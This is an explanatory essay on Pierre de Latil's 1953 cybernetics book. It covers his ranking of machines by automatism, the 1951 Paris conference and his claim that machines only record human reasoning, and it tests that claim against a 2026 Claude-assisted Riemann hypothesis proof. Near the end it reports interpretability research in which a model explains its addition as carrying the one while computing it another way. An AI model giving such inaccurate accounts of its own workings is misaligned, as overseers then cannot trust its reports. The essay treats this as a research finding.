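# Pierre de Latil's views on whether machines can think

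## Who was Pierre de Latil, and what kind of book did he write?

Pierre de Latil was a French science journalist who wrote one of the first books for the general public explaining cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Gallimard published the book in Paris in 1953 as *La pensée artificielle* ("Artificial Thought"), and an English translation, *Thinking by Machine*, came out in 1956. De Latil used "artificial thought" to mean reasoning that people had already done and then handed over to a machine.

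De Latil died in 2001. Some reference works give his birth year as 1903, but *‘French’ Cybernetics* (Johnson, 2014), an article on how cybernetics reached French readers, gives 1905. He was science correspondent of the newspaper *Le Figaro*, wrote science books for children, and in 1968 was president of the French association of science journalists. He also belonged to the Cercle d'études cybernétiques, a study circle of specialists that began in 1949 and held fourteen sessions between 1951 and 1953. He liked bold forecasts, and in 1959 he shocked French librarians by suggesting that the national library would one day fit into six square centimetres (Carpenter, 2018, *A Meeting that Missed its Mark*).

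### Cybernetics and feedback

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), named the field in his book *Cybernetics* (1948), after the Greek word for a steersman. De Latil recounts in his introduction that Wiener wrote the book because Enrique Freymann, director of the Paris publishing house Hermann, proposed it to him over lunch in 1947. According to Monoskop's *Cybernetics*, an online bibliography, de Latil also reports that MIT's press, which had Wiener under contract, did its best to stop the French publication until Freymann found a compromise.

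Wiener defined cybernetics broadly, to cover both what engineers call control and communication and, in words that the Open University quotes, "what in a human context is sometimes loosely described as thinking". Most French readers had to learn about this secondhand because, according to Johnson, *Cybernetics* had no French translation until 2014. Wiener's next book, however, appeared in French in 1952.

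The central idea is feedback, in which a device returns information about its result to its input so that it can correct its next action. James Watt's governor for the steam engine is an old example. As the engine speeds up, a pair of spinning weights swings outward and partly closes the steam valve, which slows the engine. If it slows too far, the weights drop and the valve opens again. Johnson reports that Albert Ducrocq, another French populariser of the 1950s, preferred the example of a ship. The captain names the destination, the pilot works out the course and the helmsman steers. The ship drifts, so the pilot has to keep comparing its actual path with the planned one and sending the helmsman new orders. Engineers writing in English call the gap between the two paths an error. De Latil insisted that machines do not make errors, so he would only call it an *écart*, a deviation (p. 87).

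### The tortoises and the homeostat

Two British machines of the late 1940s turned this idea into something an audience could watch, and de Latil's book draws on both.

W. Grey Walter, a physiologist in Bristol, built small wheeled robots that he called tortoises. The prototype was Elmer, and its better-known successor was Elsie. Boden lists the parts in *Grey Walter's Anticipatory Tortoises*: two valves, two relays, two motors, two condensers and a single sensor, for light or touch. One motor drove the tortoise forward and the other steered it, and a photoelectric cell turned with the steering. In the dark, the steering motor ran at full speed and the drive motor at half, so the tortoise wandered while its cell swept the room. When moderate light struck the cell, the steering motor cut out and the drive motor went to full speed. With its cell and wheels now pointing at the lamp, the tortoise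 ran towards it. Close to a bright lamp, the stronger light switched the steering motor back on at half speed, and the tortoise swung away. Each movement changed the light on the cell, which in turn determined the next movement.

When the shell bumped into furniture, it closed a circuit that made the tortoise back off. The tortoise did not get stuck between two equally bright lamps, because its sweeping photocell always met one first. Each tortoise also carried a small lamp, so when it faced a mirror or another tortoise, it would approach, touch, retreat and approach again. Walter later added a learning circuit, CORA, modelled on Pavlov's experiments with dogs. If a whistle blew just before a flash of light often enough, a tortoise connected to CORA would come to the whistle alone, though an occasional flash was needed to maintain the response.

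The English psychiatrist Ross Ashby built the homeostat, a stationary machine whose first successful test was in March 1948, according to the University of Illinois Archives. Haug (2016), in *The Thinking Machine*, describes four identical units wired to one another, each with a metal vane that dipped into a trough of water. Whenever a vane was off the centre of its trough, its unit sent current to the others and moved their vanes, so a push on one set all four swinging. Each unit also fed current back to its own vane, with the feedback setting taken from a table of random values. The unit kept stepping through the table as long as its vane was off centre. Eventually the four units reached a combination of settings that brought every vane to rest. Ashby called this "ultrastability" and regarded it as equivalent to a brain's capacity to learn.

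Elsie's three rules never changed, whereas the homeostat altered its own connections until it became stable, without anyone having to specify which combination would work. That difference matters a good deal for de Latil's ranking of machines.

Scholars still disagree about how much either machine proved. Carpenter, a computer scientist, sees "a nice illusion of directed behaviour" in both the homeostat and the tortoise. Boden takes the tortoises far more seriously, as models of a very simple nervous system with in effect two neurones. In her view, they demonstrated how complex behaviour can come from a few simple responses, an idea that roboticists picked up again only in the late 1980s. Many scientists in the 1950s dismissed the tortoises as toys, but Boden notes that de Latil called them "revolutionary" and wrote at length about their implications for science and philosophy.

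### The Paris conference of January 1951

De Latil had the chance to watch both inventors present their machines on a single afternoon. From 8 to 13 January 1951 the CNRS, France's national research organisation, held a conference in Paris on calculating machines and human thought. The printed programme, CNRS's *Les machines à calculer et la pensée humaine* (1951), lists him among the members as "homme de lettres" (man of letters). Carpenter estimates that about 270 people attended, most of them French. Mouyssinat's *Naissance de l'intelligence artificielle* (2019) counts 268 from eleven countries, and Monoskop gives about 300. They heard thirty-eight papers in three sections, on the machines, the mathematics they served, and their relation to logic and the nervous system.

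On Monday the conference's organiser, Louis Couffignal, showed the pilot model of the calculating machine he was building at the Institut Blaise Pascal. On Friday morning Gonzalo Torres Quevedo presented his late father's chess automaton, which could checkmate a lone king with a king and rook. Ashby's homeostat and Walter's "artificial animals" followed after lunch, and then Wiener spoke on how a machine might recognise a shape.

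The discussions went straight to machine intelligence. Mouyssinat quotes Georges Boulanger, a professor at Mons, who asked whether a machine could one day become conscious of itself. A participant named Salet replied that it was scientifically meaningless to affirm or deny consciousness in a machine, and that a machine's intelligence only ever reflected its designer's. He would call a machine intelligent in the proper sense once machines could invent and build other machines. As soon as Ashby finished speaking, Louis Lapicque, the eminent physiologist who chaired the section, attacked him, maintaining that the homeostat was a very imperfect likeness of the human brain. Another member, Pottier, drew the opposite lesson from the homeostat, arguing that a machine built on the same principle could learn by testing its own hypotheses and remembering which had worked. Walter spoke last, saying,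 "Here ends the congress of sorcerer's apprentices." De Latil's book came out two years later, when the argument was already well under way.

Carpenter finds little recognition in the published record of how important the stored-program computer was. Such a computer holds its instructions in memory along with its data, so one machine can run any programme, including one that learns, without being rewired. Maurice Wilkes of Cambridge described daily work with EDSAC, a computer of this kind, but the proceedings record no discussion of his talk. F. M. Colebrook, who reported on the Pilot ACE computer at Britain's National Physical Laboratory, seems to have been the only speaker to mention Alan Turing, and he cited Turing's mathematical paper of 1936. Nobody mentioned Turing's "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", published only a few months before the meeting, in which he asked whether machines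 can think. Carpenter grants that he is judging with hindsight, and that at least three people in the audience had read the 1936 paper.

No one in Paris demonstrated such a computer either, which sets the meeting apart from other early computer conferences, according to History of Information's *The Paris symposium, "Les Machines á calculer et la pensée humaine," Occurs*. Couffignal's prototype had a small memory for data and none for programmes. De Latil held up Couffignal's work as a model of European finesse against American "gigantisme" (pp. 233, 238–41). Johnson notes that Couffignal's preference for more powerful calculating units over stored programmes set French computing back significantly during the 1950s. De Latil placed computers outside cybernetics proper (p. 228), and his low opinion of them probably owed something to the people among whom he learned about them.

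### The book

The first chapter, "Une science explosive", begins with the atomic bomb. De Latil wrote that cybernetics promised the greatest revolution of all, as much philosophical as scientific (pp. 13–14). He thought the atomic revolution had affected only technology and had merely confirmed by experiment what physicists and chemists had slowly worked out in theory, whereas cybernetics was developing with "astonishing, detonating" speed. The comparison is uneven, since he judges atomic science by the age of its ideas and cybernetics by how fast it was spreading. But he meant it literally, and warned readers not to take it for a mere effect of style.

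De Latil was just as keen to show that cybernetics had French origins. The physicist André-Marie Ampère had used the word *cybernétique* in the nineteenth century for a branch of the science of government (pp. 23–24). Pascal had built a calculating machine, and Descartes had compared animals to machines (pp. 25–26). The physiologist Claude Bernard had described how the body keeps its internal conditions steady (pp. 107, 270), and Couffignal had worked on binary calculation before the war. Johnson finds none of these references inaccurate. He argues that together they gave an "Anglo-Saxon" science a French and European ancestry, and that de Latil pressed the point most persistently of the three French authors he compares. French scientists had spent the war largely cut off from their English-speaking colleagues, and afterwards felt that they had fallen behind.

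Johnson names three more chapters. "Vers les usines sans hommes" ("Towards factories without people") covers automatic control in industry. In "Le Règne artificiel" ("The Artificial Kingdom"), de Latil classifies machines by their degree of automatism, or how far they run on their own, and a table on the back flap shows the full scheme. "Les Machines à calculer" explains the principles of mechanical calculation and the recent history of electronic computers in Europe and the United States. By the closing pages, he extends the subject to nature as a whole, which he describes as the ultimate self-regulating system. He bases this view on the *clinamen*, the slight swerve that ancient atomists attributed to falling atoms (pp. 165, 323–25).

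Carpenter says the book was aimed at younger readers, but Johnson classes it as a serious explanatory work for an educated public. The English edition supports Johnson's view, since it ran to 353 pages and cost 45 shillings, three times as much as a cookery book announced in the same column of the *New Zealand Listener*.

### Translations and reception

Y. M. Golla translated the book into English. Boden says the translator was related to the neurologist Frederick Golla, Grey Walter's superior in Bristol. Sidgwick and Jackson published the translation in London in 1956, and Houghton Mifflin published it in Boston the following year. Monoskop lists a Spanish edition (Buenos Aires, 1958), a Portuguese one (São Paulo, 1959) and an Italian one (Milan, 1962). The Brazilian publisher was still reissuing the book in 1973. Carpenter calls it "an enormous success". He gives no sales figures, but four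 translations in nine years fit that description.

The science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov wrote a foreword, which is four pages long in the Boston edition according to a bookseller's description, Biblio's *Thinking by Machine*. Carpenter adds that the book had Wiener's "personal approval", but does not quote Wiener or say where he gave it. This approval does not necessarily mean that Wiener agreed with everything in the book, because he worried about automation far more than de Latil did.

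Reviews from the 1950s are scarce. The New Zealand Listener's *Acknowledgments* (1957), the one notice that is easy to find, is a single paragraph that neither praises nor attacks the book. It says de Latil aims to show that studying functional activity matters more than explaining nature by causes, and it quotes him: "The logic of effects must be re-investigated from its very beginnings." It is not known how critics of the time judged his reasoning about machines.

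A reader today without a printed copy has to rely on other writers' accounts of de Latil's book. Johnson's is by far the most useful, quoting or citing some thirty-five pages of the French text, including the opening, the definition of a machine, the passage on whether machines think and the remarks on human control. Boden attests to de Latil's enthusiasm for the tortoises, and the notice in the *Listener* quotes one sentence of Golla's English translation. The book's photographs have circulated more widely than its text. Husbands and Holland (2012), in *Warren McCulloch and the British Cyberneticians*, reproduce its picture of Ashby, Walter, Wiener and the American neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch in Paris. Readers need the book itself to check de Latil's detailed descriptions of particular machines and most of the argument that connects the quoted passages.

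## How did he rank machines by autonomy and learning?

De Latil ranked machines on a scale of automatism that started with the hand tool. The further a machine could carry out a task without a person deciding each step, the higher it ranked. Each higher degree meant that people had handed over more of their own reasoning.

Others in de Latil's circle were attempting something similar, though he wrote for general readers. *L'impossible constitution d'une théorie générale des machines?* (Le Roux, 2009) compares three general theories of machines by members of the Cercle d'études cybernétiques. The architect Jacques Lafitte set out the first in 1932 and modelled it on biological evolution. Couffignal's "mechanical analysis" of 1938 anticipated the practice of describing a machine by its functions. In the early 1950s the mathematician Jacques Riguet was working on an algebraic version.

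### From the hand tool to feedback

Johnson describes four of the degrees. Degree zero is the simple hand tool, which does nothing unless someone moves it. At the second degree, which de Latil associated with classical mechanics, a machine follows a rigid programme, or fixed sequence of actions. The mathematician Georges-Théodule Guilbaud, who published his own introduction to cybernetics in 1954, gives clockwork, the pianola and the punched-card loom as examples of rigid machines. At the third degree, the programme becomes "sensitive" and varies with conditions outside the machine. At the fourth degree are the reactive and adaptive machines of the cybernetic era, which correct themselves by feedback. De Latil thought electronics had made the shift away from rigid programmes possible in the first half of the twentieth century.

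Johnson does not describe the first degree or say how many degrees there are in all. He reproduces the table from the back flap as an illustration but does not describe all of it in the text. No source outside the book documents what de Latil placed at the first degree or at the very top.

A heating system can illustrate the difference between the degrees, though de Latil did not use this example and its numbers are invented. The task is to keep a room at 20 °C. A second-degree heater runs on a clock and supplies 15 degrees of warming every day, so the room reaches 20 °C when it is 5 °C outside but only 15 °C when it is 0 °C outside. A third-degree heater measures the outdoor temperature and supplies the difference, so the room reaches 20 °C on both days. If someone then opens a window, which cools the room by 4 degrees, the heater's output stays the same because the outdoor temperature has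 not changed, and the room falls to 16 °C.

A fourth-degree heater also measures the room's temperature. It adds 9 degrees of heating for every degree the room is below 20 °C. If the room settles *d* degrees below 20 °C, the window lowers the temperature by 4 degrees and the extra heating raises it by 9*d*, so *d* = 4 − 9*d*. That makes 10*d* = 4 and *d* = 0.4, so the room settles at 19.6 °C. The same rule would deal with a draught under the door, because it works without anyone having to foresee the cause of the heat loss.

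Feedback of this kind reduces the deviation but does not quite remove it, because the extra heating would stop if the room got back to 20 °C. A stronger correction, such as 39 degrees for each degree of shortfall, would leave a gap of only 0.1 degrees. But heat takes time to reach the thermometer, and a heater that reacts strongly to an old reading will overshoot. De Latil pointed out the delay in this sort of control (p. 104).

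The fourth-degree heater still measures the weather, so it contains the third-degree one. Guilbaud made much the same point about real machines. He thought the rigid and responsive kinds were more like stages in a progression from one machine to the next than two classes, and that many devices had evolved a hierarchy of adjustments, some subordinate to others (pp. 30–32). Giving a whole machine a single number can hide this hierarchy.

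### Who, what and how

De Latil used a different criterion for the higher, cybernetic levels. Johnson reports in a footnote that the table grades them by the relative freedom of the *qui*, the *quoi* and the *comment* (the who, the what and the how).

Johnson's quotations help to explain only one of the three words, *qui* ("who"). Near the end of the book, de Latil writes that people change their own *qui* when they invent artificial organs for sensing the world or acting on it (pp. 316, 320). So the word seems to refer to the make-up of whatever is acting, including what it can detect and reach, rather than to the person giving the orders. The other two words plausibly mean what a machine does or aims at and how it does so, though Johnson quotes no definition of either.

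On that reading, an ordinary thermostat has very little freedom over its *quoi*. According to McGill University's *Tool Module* on cybernetics, a thermostat can hold a room at 21 °C, but someone outside the system must raise the setting to 25 °C. Likewise, the fourth-degree heater automatically adjusts how much heat it supplies, but a person chooses the 20 °C target.

Philosophers could object that a machine whose aim comes from someone else has no autonomy at all. *Are we heading toward an autonomization of machines?* presents two options, either accepting that autonomy comes in degrees or following the word's Greek roots and reserving it for beings that are a law to themselves. By the stricter definition, no human being would really be free either. De Latil's scale depends on the looser sense, which is also more useful for comparing a loom with a thermostat.

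### The tortoises, the homeostat and learning

De Latil's warmest praise went to Grey Walter's tortoises. *Épigraphe*, a page of quotations about machines, reprints his description of them from pages 29–30. He writes that they have the attributes of a life of their own, not just the outward look of life that the makers of old clockwork figures had "rather naively" pursued. A tortoise seeks light when its battery runs low. Once the battery is full, it seeks a softer light to rest in, uses up its charge in the search, and starts the cycle again. De Latil first says that the tortoises turn light into electricity, then admits that they would have to feed on sunlight for months to gain a few moments of life. In practice they recharged from the mains in a brightly lit kennel.

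He also calls their behaviour "absolutely unpredictable", but he explains this by its complexity rather than by free choice. The tortoise responds to three levels of brightness, and its response to each depends on whether it is hungry, less hungry or not hungry. That gives nine cases for a single lamp, and most rooms have several lamps. De Latil says that a person who tried to calculate the outcome would get lost. The circuits still followed fixed rules, but an observer could not forecast the path because it depended on small details of the room, the starting position and the battery. A rolling die is hard to forecast for similar reasons, so unpredictability alone does not show a high degree of automatism.

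De Latil's better argument is that the tortoise balances opposed tendencies. He thinks its likeness to animals is more than superficial because it too is divided between contrary "feelings" (the quotation marks are his), drawn to the lamp but backing away from the chair in front of it. He compares the old automata to a bad novelist's characters, who are wholly consistent and so never come alive, whereas Elsie and Elmer "dare to claim" to come near to life. Asaro, in *An historical essay on cybernetics*, is much less enthusiastic. He finds the tortoise "fairly simple and theoretically trivial", though he credits Walter's machines as pioneering work in robotics. Both judgements can be right, because a simple circuit can balance two tendencies and so behave less mechanically than clockwork, though that does not make it alive.

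De Latil's clearest statement on learning is in the same passage, where he says that the tortoise Walter trained to come to a whistle had "literally" learned, just as Pavlov's dogs had. Another was "educated" to stop when its master clapped to warn it of an obstacle. By learning he evidently means that experience gave the machine a response it did not have before. He uses such words more freely here than later in the book, where he warns against crediting machines with memory or judgement (pp. 212–13).

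There is no documented figure for where de Latil placed Ashby's homeostat on the scale. Johnson does not quote him on it, and the passage about the tortoises does not mention it. The homeostat would fit the fourth degree, which is described as adaptive, and might fit one of the levels above.

The homeostat changed its own connections until it became stable, which the fourth-degree heater cannot do. If an electrician wired that heater backwards, it would cut the heating whenever the room was too cold, and feedback would make the room colder still. A heater built on Ashby's principle would keep trying other settings, including reversed ones, until the temperature stayed near 20 °C. According to Asaro, this idea of a goal-directed search became central to artificial intelligence. The homeostat's learning was seriously limited, however, because it kept no record of the settings that had worked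 before and had to search again after each new upset.

### Why computers ranked low

De Latil ranked electronic computers well below the top. They were automatic, and they calculated faster and more reliably than any human could, but their programme was rigid and fully determined in advance (pp. 228, 247). Johnson says only that they stood relatively low in the table, but a rigid programme is the mark of the second degree, which would place them with the pianola.

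De Latil recognized the technical merits of computers. He thought engineers had made the decisive progress of his time by escaping the inertia of moving metal parts through the use of electrons, whose inertia is practically nil on a human scale (p. 246). But he did not rank machines by speed. He thought that computers astonished people because they were the newest electronic machines and did work that in humans belongs to the brain, and he expected the astonishment to last only "for a few years yet" (p. 246). Ducrocq also distinguished computers from cybernetic machines, and Guilbaud complained that some accounts confused *servo-mécanismes* with mechanical *cerveaux*, or brains.

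Asaro gives the room thermostat as an example of negative feedback in a very simple mechanism. If feedback is what raises a machine to the fourth degree, a thermostat ranks above a room-sized electronic computer. De Latil could have accepted this, since he was measuring how a machine deals with the unexpected, and a thermostat does respond when an open window changes the room's temperature. But it shows that his scale has little to do with intelligence in the ordinary sense.

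De Latil borrowed two phrases from Pascal to explain why he preferred Couffignal's work to American "gigantisme". He thought the Americans had the *esprit de géométrie*, the mind that reasons step by step from principles, while European science had the *esprit de finesse*, which grasps a subtle matter at once (pp. 233, 238–41).

Events soon went against him. Carpenter says that Logabax, which had the contract to build Couffignal's machine, went bankrupt in 1952, the year before de Latil's book came out, and that the project failed. In 1955 Couffignal's institute took delivery of an Elliott 402, a British stored-program computer. By 1951 the French engineer F.-H. Raymond, founder of the Société d'Electronique et d'Automatisme, was already developing a stored-program machine, the kind that eventually prevailed, but Couffignal asked him to speak at the Paris conference only about analogue machines.

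### The scale and the stored program

"Rigid" fairly described a calculator that performs a fixed series of operations on the numbers its operator supplies. It was already doubtful for the stored-program computers of 1951, whose next instruction could depend on a result they had just obtained. For example, a programme for finding the square root of 2 might start with a guess of 1.5, whose square, 2.25, is too high. It then averages 1.5 with 2 ÷ 1.5 and gets about 1.4167, whose square is 2.007. One more round gives 1.41422, and the programme stops when the gap is small enough. Like the heater, it returns a deviation to the input and reduces it. De Latil might have replied that the rule for making the correction never changes, but the thermostat's rule never changes either.

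Learning fits the scale less easily. Anthony Oettinger's *Programming a Digital Computer to Learn* (1952) describes programmes he wrote for EDSAC, the Cambridge computer. One simulated a shopper looking for an item in a set of shops. The shopper searched at random the first time, noted some of what it found on the way, and on a later errand went straight to the right shop. So a computer had learned, in de Latil's sense of acquiring a new response from experience, before *La pensée artificielle* appeared.

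Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, went much further in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959). His programme played draughts by looking a few moves ahead and scoring the positions it could reach. The score was a weighted sum of features such as the number of pieces and the freedom to move. Samuel had a version called Alpha, which changed its weights during the game, play one called Beta, which kept its weights fixed. Alpha compared its earlier score for a position with the score it got by looking further ahead, and shifted the weights to reduce the difference. If Alpha won, Beta adopted Alpha's weights for the next game. The programme used 16 of 38 available features at a time and replaced the least useful ones. Samuel reported that after eight or ten hours of play such a programme could beat the person who wrote it.

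By de Latil's criteria, this programme belongs at the fourth degree at least, because it reduces a deviation and adapts the rule by which it judges a position. Yet it ran on an IBM 704, a commercial computer that could also process a payroll, which is second-degree work. The degree therefore depends on the programme as well as the machine. De Latil's scale still works if it is applied to what a machine is doing at a given time, but his ranking of computers as a class does not hold.

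Samuel's programme also suggests why de Latil wanted several measures for the upper levels. It had considerable freedom in how it played but hardly any in its goal, because Samuel fixed the weight on having more pieces than the opponent to keep the programme playing to win.

Recent scales for AI agents, programmes that carry out tasks over many steps, define autonomy by the user's role. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) lists five such roles: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An operator directs the work throughout, an approver steps in only when the agent needs consent, and an observer can do little more than watch or stop it. The paper treats the level of autonomy as a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. A developer can use the same AI model to build an agent that asks before every step or one that never asks.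 The IBM 704 illustrates the same point. De Latil also ranked running alone and adapting on a single scale, though a machine can do one without the other. A pianola plays to the end of its roll without help but learns nothing, whereas Samuel's programme improved with practice but, against a human opponent, had to wait for a person after every move.

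## Did he believe that machines could think?

De Latil did not believe that machines think as people do, and he considered the question badly put. In his view, a machine carries out reasoning that a person has already done. He also held that words such as "memory" and "judgement" apply to people, so he thought it fruitless to ask whether a machine has them. These two claims need separate tests, because a machine might discover something new without having a mind. The claim about reasoning now looks much weaker than the claim about words.

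### A recorder of thought

Johnson calls the book's title "something of a rhetorical trap" because it leads readers to expect a machine that reproduces human thought. De Latil instead defines the machine as an *enregistreur de pensée*, a recorder of thought (p. 47). He writes there that at every degree of automatism, a machine takes charge of a piece of reasoning it has recorded.

Watt's governor illustrates what he probably meant. An engineer reasoned that an engine running too fast needs less steam, and the governor reduces the steam without anyone repeating that reasoning. A thermostat likewise follows its designer's rule, even in a cold spell the designer never imagined.

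Ashby's homeostat is a harder case because Ashby supplied the rule for searching but did not know which settings would work. De Latil could reply that the homeostat had recorded Ashby's reasoning about how to search. That would save the definition, but he would have to concede that no person had worked out the solution itself beforehand.

### The false problem

De Latil thought it would be a mistake to credit even future cybernetic machines with attention, memory, judgement or imagination (pp. 212–13). Johnson reports this conclusion without the argument for it, but de Latil's charge of anthropomorphism suggests that he thought people see a machine do something they would need judgement to do, and infer that the machine has judgement. On this reading, the puzzle about artificial thought arises only because people have described the machine in human terms.

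De Latil may have meant that machines lack judgement and memory, or that "judgement" and "memory" are poor labels for what goes on in people too. The second reading fits better with what he says next. He expected autonomous machines to make people reconsider human thought and question the traditional divisions of the mind. He thought the study of the machine would become the basis of the study of man, in "an extraordinary but inevitable reversal", though the result would still be a properly human science (p. 213).

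A tortoise that works its way round a chair and then heads back to the lamp suggests how this could happen. Its circuit has no separate part for remembering its goal or deciding when to resume, though an observer might think it does both. Contact with the chair interrupts its response to light for a while, and then that response takes over again. If so few parts can produce this behaviour, an animal may not need a distinct faculty of memory to behave the same way.

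De Latil did not keep to his own rule. In the passage on the tortoises that *Épigraphe* reprints, he writes that the tortoise remembers the bump, puts its fear of another one before the attraction of the light, and then recalls its goal. He also says that it weighs the pros and cons, and that when it meets an obstacle it is sometimes cautious and sometimes loses patience. He puts quotation marks round "feelings" but not round "remembers". Perhaps he only wanted to be vivid for general readers, but it is hard to describe a tortoise's behaviour for more than a sentence or two without such words, which suggests that they have some use.

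His call for a new "logic of effects", quoted in the *New Zealand Listener*, points the same way, since it puts what things do ahead of what causes them. Feedback makes this attractive, because the effect of one action becomes part of the cause of the next. A causal account of the governor is therefore circular, but an engineer who knows that it keeps the engine at a steady speed knows most of what he needs to. But someone who explains things by what they do will struggle to deny that a machine has memory if it stores a result and uses it later.

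His picture of nature as the ultimate self-regulating system also raises a difficulty. A living body holds its temperature steady, though no engineer recorded any reasoning in it. If nature can regulate itself this way, then self-regulation does not have to be delegated human thought, and a machine might in principle acquire some of it in another way. Johnson quotes nothing to show whether de Latil noticed this.

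### Turing, Ashby and de Broglie

Alan Turing also thought "Can machines think?" was a bad question. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) he called it "too meaningless to deserve discussion" and replaced it with a test in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He predicted that in about fifty years a computer would do so well in this test that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of being right after five minutes.

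De Latil wanted people to stop using mental words for machines, but Turing expected usage to change, so that by the end of the century educated people would talk of machines thinking without anyone objecting. One of his sample exchanges contrasts with de Latil's insistence that machines do not make errors. Asked to add 34,957 and 70,764, the hidden player waits about thirty seconds and answers 105,621. The correct sum is 105,721, and a mistake like this could help a machine pass for a person.

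Turing's treatment of learning is a stronger objection to the idea that a machine is a recorder. He wanted his definition of a machine to include one that works but whose builders cannot satisfactorily describe how, because they developed it largely by experiment. Near the end of the paper he proposes building a simple "child" programme and educating it with rewards and punishments, and he expects the teacher to be largely ignorant of what goes on inside it. Such a teacher would have no finished reasoning for the machine to record.

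In "Can a Mechanical Chess-player Outplay its Designer?", Ashby argued that a machine can surpass the person who made it. According to Asaro's *Bibliography* (1999), the article appeared in the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* in 1952, a year before de Latil's book. The designer gives the machine a source of random variation and a way of keeping whatever wins, including variations the designer would never have thought of. Evolution had produced skilful animals in much the same way without a designer. Samuel's draughts programme, which learned to beat its author, later showed that Ashby was right, although it relied more on adjusting weights than on chance.

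The physicist Louis de Broglie, who won the Nobel Prize in 1929, took a position closer to de Latil's. He gave the opening speech at the Paris conference of 1951, as Carpenter notes, and set out his views at greater length in an essay, *Sens philosophique et portée pratique de la Cybernétique*. He accepted that calculating machines have logical faculties "in a sense", and even memory, as their builders use the word. But he thought that their speed and reliability came from their being automatic, and that this also left them without any creative faculty or desire to go beyond what people already know. Following the physicist Léon Brillouin, he wrote that they can only do the work people built them to do. He also thought that they lack consciousness of their own existence, without which he found thought inconceivable. He concluded that cybernetics alone would not solve the "triple enigma" of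 life, consciousness and thought.

De Broglie gives an example of why information tends to get lost. Suppose he sends a telegram explaining why he cannot prove a certain theorem. Faults on the line may garble the message, but they will never turn it into the missing proof. Unlike a telegraph line, Ashby's chess-player can recognise an improvement and keep it. A machine that could recognise a valid step in a proof would also differ from a telegraph line.

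### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Since the 1950s, machines of the kind Turing imagined have become common. A language model, for instance, starts as a very large set of adjustable numbers. During training, a programme has the model predict the next word in a text, compares the prediction with the real word, and shifts the numbers slightly to reduce the gap, which de Latil would have recognised as an *écart*. Engineers write the rule for these adjustments, but nobody writes the methods the finished model uses.

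In November 2026 such a model helped to settle the most famous open problem in mathematics, the Riemann hypothesis. As Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, the hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. It dates from 1859 and states that all the function's non-trivial zeros lie on a single line. This implies that the number of primes up to any given size stays as close as possible to its expected value. Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at the AI company Anthropic, proved it with the company's model, Claude. They released the proof on 20 November in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

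The proof is correct. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes compiling all 175,187 files on computers at the University of Waterloo and finding that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. A second, independently written checker went through nearly 1.5 million declarations without finding an error. Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines instead of 17 million, which also passed.

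Alpöge contributed a great deal. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes his statement in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. In it, Alpöge recalls that he had them both work on combining two quite different ideas from a simplified setting, and that he guided Claude to the right analogous situation in the full problem. After that, he writes, Claude "began to leave me in awe".

He gives one example. The proof derives from an argument by the mathematician Sergei Stepanov for a related problem, in which polynomials replace whole numbers. Stepanov's method uses multiplicity, the number of times a polynomial vanishes at the same point. A polynomial of degree 100 that vanishes ten times at each of certain points can have at most ten such points, so high multiplicity tightly limits how many there are. Mathematicians detect multiplicity by differentiating, but there is no obvious way to differentiate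 a whole number. Alpöge and Claude looked instead at long chains of "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. Claude proposed that the chain for a sum over the primes up to X should have √X links, or a thousand links for a sum up to a million. Alpöge expected this one line to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

De Latil has a serious defence here. Claude learned from human writing, much of it mathematics, so one could call it a recorder on a scale he never imagined. The central strategy goes back to Stepanov, and the Lean proof draws on many published results. *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!* (Marcus, 2026) argues that current AI could not have solved the problem alone, and that a brilliant mathematician with the right instincts drove the whole process for months.

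Marcus is right that this was a collaboration, but his argument concerns how much help Claude needed. De Latil's definition requires that a person had already done the reasoning the machine carried out, and no one had. Mowshowitz reports that as late as July, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected a proof in the 2040s. Even afterwards, mathematicians had to work to find out how the argument goes, which would not normally be necessary if the machine had only replayed a person's reasoning. Rubinstein's guide for human readers, a 265-page draft, still rests the main inequality on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove.

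Saying that Claude recombined what it had learned from people does not help much either, because Alpöge also learned his number theory from people, and Stepanov's argument was as available to him as to Claude. If learning from human work makes something a recorder of human thought, then every mathematician is one, and the word no longer distinguishes machines from people. De Latil's definition fits the governor and the punched-card loom very well, but not a system that can supply a missing step in a proof.

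### Do mental words apply to language models?

None of this shows that Claude has a mind. Someone could accept that it found a new step and still agree with de Latil that talk of its "imagination" is anthropomorphism. In his day people could do little but argue about this, because they could already see a tortoise's circuits and that didn't settle the question. Researchers can now look for the processes inside a language model and interfere with them.

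In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the model answered "Austin". They found a pattern of activity in the model that represented Texas, though the word "Texas" was not in the sentence. When they replaced that pattern with the one for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". So the model had worked out the state and used it to find the capital, instead of repeating a familiar association. It seems fair to call this reasoning, at least if reasoning means reaching a conclusion through an intermediate step.

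The same work also gives some support to de Latil's warning. To add 36 and 59, the model used one pathway to estimate the size of the answer and another to work out the last digit. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school. The model had learned how people explain addition separately from how to add, so anyone who took its explanation at face value, as they might a person's, would have been wrong about how it got the answer.

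Philosophers who reject machine minds are usually concerned with something deeper than intermediate steps. *Remembering the Human Microcosm in the Age of Mechanized Intelligence*, an essay on AI, revives an argument from Raymond Ruyer, a French philosopher who was writing about cybernetics in the same years as de Latil. Ruyer thought that a living being is present to itself as a whole. The essay argues that a machine has no such "self-survey" because an engineer puts it together part by part and only its users, from outside, take in what it does. The premise about engineers no longer holds for trained models, because nobody assembled their inner organisation. But that does not refute Ruyer, since an organisation that arose by training could also lack any unified experience.

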